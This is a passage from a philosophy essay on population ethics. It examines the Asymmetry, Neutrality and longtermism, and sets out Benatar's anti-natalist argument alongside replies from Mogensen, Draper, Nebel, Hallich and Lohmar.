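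A simple way to extend the critical-range model is to calculate the expected sum for each value of *c*. Suppose a policy reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million, and survival would mean ten billion future people with an average welfare of 5. The policy adds 10,000 people and 50,000 units of welfare in expectation. If it lowers present people's welfare by 40,000 units, the expected sum changes by 10,000 − 10,000*c*, so the policy is incommensurate with doing nothing. If it lowers their welfare by 60,000, it is worse. But if it raises their welfare by 40,000, the change is 90,000 − 10,000*c*, and the policy is still not better than doing nothing. It is good for everyone alive and makes extinction less likely, but it also increases the expected number of people, which prevents it from being an improvement.

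This affects the debate about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Kieran Setiya argued in 2022 that if Neutrality is right, longtermists are wrong to treat small risks of extinction as overwhelmingly important, because extra lives don't in themselves make the world better. Steele replied in a talk the same year that Neutrality doesn't let us avoid the longtermist conclusion, and has since written on the subject in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. If we rank populations of the same size by their total wellbeing, then for any loss to people alive today, adding enough new people with good lives prevents us from saying that the sacrifice makes things worse, even though the new lives don't outweigh the loss.

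Steele finds the effect on gains more disturbing. Setiya compares world peace with the death of 99 per cent of humanity and with extinction. Most people would say that world peace is the best of the three and extinction the worst. If Neutrality is true, the death of 99 per cent and extinction are plausibly incommensurate, which fits Setiya's argument. But world peace and extinction are then plausibly incommensurate too, even though peace is far better for everyone alive and would be followed by many excellent lives.

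Steele concludes that Neutrality can also be demanding, and that critics of longtermism would do better to challenge its empirical assumptions. The claim that Neutrality can be demanding seems too strong. If a sacrifice is incommensurate with doing nothing, it follows neither that we ought to make it nor that we may refuse, and as Rabinowicz admits, it is difficult to say how anyone should choose between incommensurate options. Steele is more convincing in saying that predictions about future people, which Neutrality seemed to let us ignore, matter to decisions that affect people now.

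Someone who holds the Asymmetry only as a claim about obligations has more freedom, because we may be entitled, as Broome suggests, to ignore how population affects the goodness of the world. A government could then count the harm a catastrophe would do to its victims as a reason to prevent it, without first showing that extinction would be worse.

Qureshi and Wiblin, who published an interview with Mogensen recorded on 3 December 2025, report that he thinks we should remain committed to humanity's survival while taking the philosophical arguments for extinction seriously. This is compatible with his doubts about what the Asymmetry implies, because in the 2023 report he treats it as one of several theories about the value of the future and says it is difficult to be confident in any one of them.

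## Benatar's claim that coming into existence is always a harm

Holtug treated the preference for extinction as a problem for the Asymmetry, but the South African philosopher David Benatar welcomes it. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argued that coming into existence is always a serious harm, that procreation is always wrong, and that it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out.

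Benatar's main argument concerns the good and bad things within one life, not the good and bad lives within a population. He asks whether existing is better or worse for the person who exists, and leaves open whether that person makes the world better.

### Four claims about pleasure and pain

Benatar uses pleasure and pain as examples of benefits and harms in general. He makes four claims:

1. Pain is bad when someone feels it.
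2. Pleasure is good when someone feels it.
3. When there is no pain, that is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy it.
4. When there is no pleasure, that is not bad, unless somebody misses out on it.

The third claim sounds odd, since a person who never exists can't be in a good state. In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), a reply to critics, Benatar explains that he means it as a comparison. He holds that the absence of pain is better than the pain would have been, judged by the interests of the person who would have felt it, but that the absence of pleasure is no worse than the pleasure would have been.

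Benatar supports these claims by arguing that they explain four common judgements. We have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. It is strange to have a child for the child's own sake, but not strange to refrain for the child's sake. We can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that we created it, but we can't regret, for a happy child's sake, that we didn't. And we are sad for people who suffer in distant countries, but not for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island.

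Benatar then compares existing with never existing and concludes that existing is worse. Never existing has the advantage of involving no pain, while existing has no advantage, because pleasure is not an advantage over its absence when nobody is deprived of it. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz objected that we would first need to know how much pleasure and pain a life contains, but Benatar replied that the amounts make no difference, so even a single pinprick in a life of bliss would make that life a harm.

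This last step applies the Decomposition Principle within one life: because pain makes existence worse in one respect and pleasure is neutral, existence is worse overall. Mogensen sets aside whether the four claims are plausible and objects only to this step.

### The case of Davina

Mogensen imagines a possible person, Davina, who would live through two periods. Here a pair of numbers gives her welfare in each period, not the lifetime welfare of two people. She might never exist, or she might have the life (1, 1), which is mildly pleasant and contains no suffering, or the life (5, −1), which has a blissful first period and some suffering in the second.

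According to Benatar, never existing is better for Davina than (5, −1), because that life contains some pain. But (5, −1) seems better for her than (1, 1), since she gains 4 in the first period and loses only 2 in the second. If both judgements were right, then by transitivity never existing would be better for her than (1, 1). Benatar denies this, writing that a life with no suffering is "neither a harm nor a benefit" and that we should be "indifferent" between such a life and never existing. So if (5, −1) is better for her than (1, 1), it can't be worse for her than never existing.

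This case has the same structure as the case of Diego and Eva, but the trade is easier to accept because Davina herself gets the benefit that makes up for her pain. In the earlier case, Eva's happiness did nothing to compensate Diego.

Benatar's word "indifferent" could mean that a painless life and never existing are equally good. In that case, since (5, −1) is better than the painless life (1, 1), it would be better than never existing. Some lives that contain pain would then be a benefit, which Benatar denies too. This reading would also make the painless lives (1, 1) and (5, 5) equally good, which is the same problem Neutrality faced.

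Southan reads the remark as saying that the painless life and never existing are incommensurate, which avoids these problems. On this reading, (5, −1) is not better than never existing. If it were, (5, 5) would be better too, but Benatar says that no painless life is a benefit. (5, −1) also can't be exactly as good as never existing, because (1, 1) would then be worse than never existing. So (5, −1) is also incommensurate with never existing. Benatar can keep his view that pleasure gives us no reason to create Davina, but he can't conclude that creating her would harm her overall.

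The argument applies to many lives besides Davina's. If we can add up welfare across a life, then any life with a positive total is better than some painless life with a smaller total, and so is not worse than never existing. The argument does not cover lives with a total of zero or less.

### Pain that happiness cannot make up for

Benatar could reply that (5, −1) is not better than (1, 1), because greater happiness at one time never makes up for pain at another. He would then have to say that no amount of happiness can outweigh even the slightest pain. If he said only that pain matters more than happiness, we could compare (5, −1) with a painless life closer to zero, such as (0.1, 0.1), as with Diego and Eva.

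Benatar may be willing to say this. Kaila Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, reports that he concedes, when discussing the Repugnant Conclusion, that a life with nothing bad in it must be better than any life that contains some pain. He adds that a painless life barely worth living is not a real possibility, because a long one would include tedium, which is a form of suffering, and a short one would be bad because it was short. Draper finds this unconvincing, since we can imagine beings who spend much of their lives feeling neither pleasure nor pain. Mogensen's argument doesn't need a life barely worth living anyway, since we can compare a painless life of (5, 5) with a life of (50, −1).

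The reply is hard to accept because it implies that eighty wonderful years with one mild headache are worse for a person than eighty years of faint contentment without one. It also fits badly with other things Benatar believes. According to his fourth claim, missing out on pleasure is bad for someone who exists, so Davina loses something if she has (1, 1) instead of (5, −1). He also thinks a life can be worth continuing even though it was not worth starting, which is easier to explain if the good things still to come can outweigh the bad.

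Benatar's page at the University of Cape Town lists his critics and his replies up to the end of 2022, but it includes neither Mogensen nor Nebel, whose paper is discussed below. Benatar's exchange with Metz comes closest to an answer, but there he only insists that his conclusion follows from the four claims and does not consider whether existing and never existing might be incommensurate.

### Two other ways to keep the asymmetry

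Draper also accepts Benatar's four claims but rejects his conclusion. On Draper's view, pain is bad unconditionally, while pleasure is good only if the person exists at some time. The standard for judging Davina's life therefore depends on whether she exists. If she does, both her pleasure and her pain count, so a life of (5, −1) is better than never existing. If she never exists, only the pain counts, so the same life is worse. Draper gives both standards equal weight, and because they rank the options differently, neither option is better overall. A life of (1, −5) is worse than never existing by both standards, so it is worse overall.

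Benatar could reach his conclusion using only the standard that applies in both cases, which is that pain is bad. Draper rejects this mainly because it implies that a very good life is worse than no life at all, which contradicts common sense. But Benatar already rejects common sense on this point. Mogensen's argument is a stronger challenge to Benatar because it starts from a judgement about painless lives that he accepts.

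Draper's approach also has a drawback. Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl can have a child now, or wait and have a different child who would be happier. Draper has to say that neither outcome is better as far as the children's own good is concerned, and holds that waiting is better because it makes for a better world. Frick's account, on which it is better that whoever exists is well off, directly implies that waiting is better.

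Jacob Nebel (2019), in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, explains the asymmetry by comparing good things to conditional desires. Suppose you want to scratch your nose if it itches. The desire is satisfied if it itches and you scratch it, frustrated if it itches and you can't, and cancelled if it doesn't itch. You should prefer no itch to an itch you can't scratch, but you needn't prefer an itch you can scratch to no itch. Nebel suggests that everything good for a person is good only on the condition that the person exists. Never existing cancels these goods, which is better than having them frustrated but neither better nor worse than having them satisfied.

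This seems to lead straight to Benatar's conclusion. Even a happy life contains some frustration, which makes it worse than never existing in some respects, and its satisfactions don't make it better in any. Nebel replies that an option can be better than another in one respect, and worse in none, without being better overall. We can see why by putting numbers into his example:

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
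|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | Ω |
| B | 6 | Ω | 5 |
| C | Ω | 5 | 6 |

B is better than A for the first person and worse for nobody, because the second and third people each exist in only one of the two outcomes and have a good life there. Likewise, C is better than B for the third person and worse for nobody, and A is better than C for the second person and worse for nobody. If being better for someone and worse for nobody were enough to make an outcome better overall, B would be better than A, C better than B, and A better than C, which is impossible if "better than" is transitive.

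The example shows that Benatar's form of inference is not generally valid when some options are incommensurate. Mogensen's argument adds that the inference fails in Davina's case, which the example alone doesn't show. The example also doesn't affect the view that never existing is at least as good as every possible life and that no options are incommensurate, which Nebel suggests may be Benatar's view. The problem about (1, 1) and (5, 5) applies to that view instead.

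### A defence of Benatar and an attack on the asymmetry

Oliver Hallich thinks Benatar is basically right. In *David Benatarʼs Argument from Asymmetry* (2022), he first criticises the argument, claiming that we can harm potential people by not creating them. He reconciles this with Benatar's view by distinguishing two kinds of harm. Failing to create a happy child harms "whoever would have been born", but no particular individual, and nobody who exists now would have been harmed by never having existed. Hallich concludes that the argument, together with some assumptions about what our lives are like, gives each of us reason to regret our existence, though it does not establish anti-natalism.

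Mogensen can agree that no existing person would have been harmed by never existing. If (5, −1) is incommensurate with never existing, Davina would have lost nothing by not being born, but it doesn't follow that she would have been better off. The pain in her life may give her a reason for regret without giving her reason to regret her life as a whole. Benatar answered Hallich and six other critics in *Misconceived* (2022).

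Jasper Lohmar, in *The Problem with Evaluating the Comparative Prudential Value of Procreation Asymmetrically* (2026, accepted by *Social Theory and Practice*), rejects the asymmetry itself. He asks whose interests we should use when we judge that never existing would be better for someone. If we use the interests of a person who exists, avoiding pain counts in favour of never existing, but missing pleasure counts against it. If we use the interests the person would have had by never existing, neither counts, because there are no such interests. Lohmar finds the same symmetry for merely possible people, and concludes that Benatar must treat his asymmetry as an unexplained fact. Nebel's conditional goods are meant to explain it, but Lohmar mentions Nebel's paper only in a footnote.

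Lohmar also repeats Campbell Brown's 2011 argument, which uses almost the same three options as Mogensen's. On Benatar's view, never existing is better than a very happy life with a little pain, and that life is better than a painless life with minimal pleasure, yet never existing is not better than the painless life. Brown concluded from this that the asymmetry is false. Mogensen shows that one can instead keep the asymmetry and deny that the very happy life is worse than never existing.

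Lohmar gives a new argument about a chain of births. Each person has 1 unit of pleasure and 1 of pain, and gains 3 more units of pleasure by having a child. On Benatar's view, the child's own pleasure doesn't count in favour of creating the child. The first birth therefore has a value of 3 − 1 = 2, which is good overall, and so does every later birth, judged when it happens. But if we judge a million births together at the start, only the first parent's gain counts, so the total is 3 − 1,000,000 and the chain as a whole is terrible, even though each birth in it is good.

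This is a strong objection to ignoring the pleasures of people who don't yet exist, but defenders of the Asymmetry need not ignore them. In the critical-range model, the million births change the sum by 3,000,000 − 1,000,000*c*, so the chain is incommensurate with having no births. Lohmar's more general complaint is harder to answer. If a happy life is good for the person and never existing is neutral, it seems the happy life must be better. Defenders of the asymmetry have to deny that never existing has a place on the same scale and still explain how a miserable life can be worse than never existing.

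### Anti-natalist arguments that Mogensen does not address

Benatar's second argument is that our lives are much worse than we think. Oliver Hallich and Michael Hauskeller explain in *Introduction* (2022) that he considers people's favourable judgements of their own lives unreliable and holds that human lives are very bad on every plausible account of wellbeing. If he is right, most lives are more like (1, −5) than (5, −1), and Mogensen's argument doesn't apply to them. Christine Overall replies that most people are glad to be alive and are the authorities on how their own lives are going. Draper is less sure and worries that Benatar may be right about optimists.

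Other arguments don't depend on whether existence is worse overall. Sam Woolfe (2020), in *Antinatalism and the Consent Argument*, contrasts Benatar's claim of overall harm with the argument that parents expose a child to unavoidable harms without being able to ask first. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin developed an influential version in 1999. She imagines a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane over an island. One bar breaks an islander's arm, and the islander keeps the gold. He may be better off overall, but he can still complain that the man had no right to injure him for a benefit he hadn't asked for. It would be different if the man had broken his arm to save him from drowning. Creating a child looks more like dropping the gold, since a child who is never born is not in danger.

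Erik Magnusson examines a related argument that we can't justify exposing someone to a risk of catastrophic harm unless the risk is necessary to advance that person's interests. A person who doesn't exist has no interests that being born would advance, so the argument counts against procreation even when the child turns out to have an excellent life. Mogensen's reply to Benatar concerns only whether existing is worse than never existing, so it does not answer this argument.
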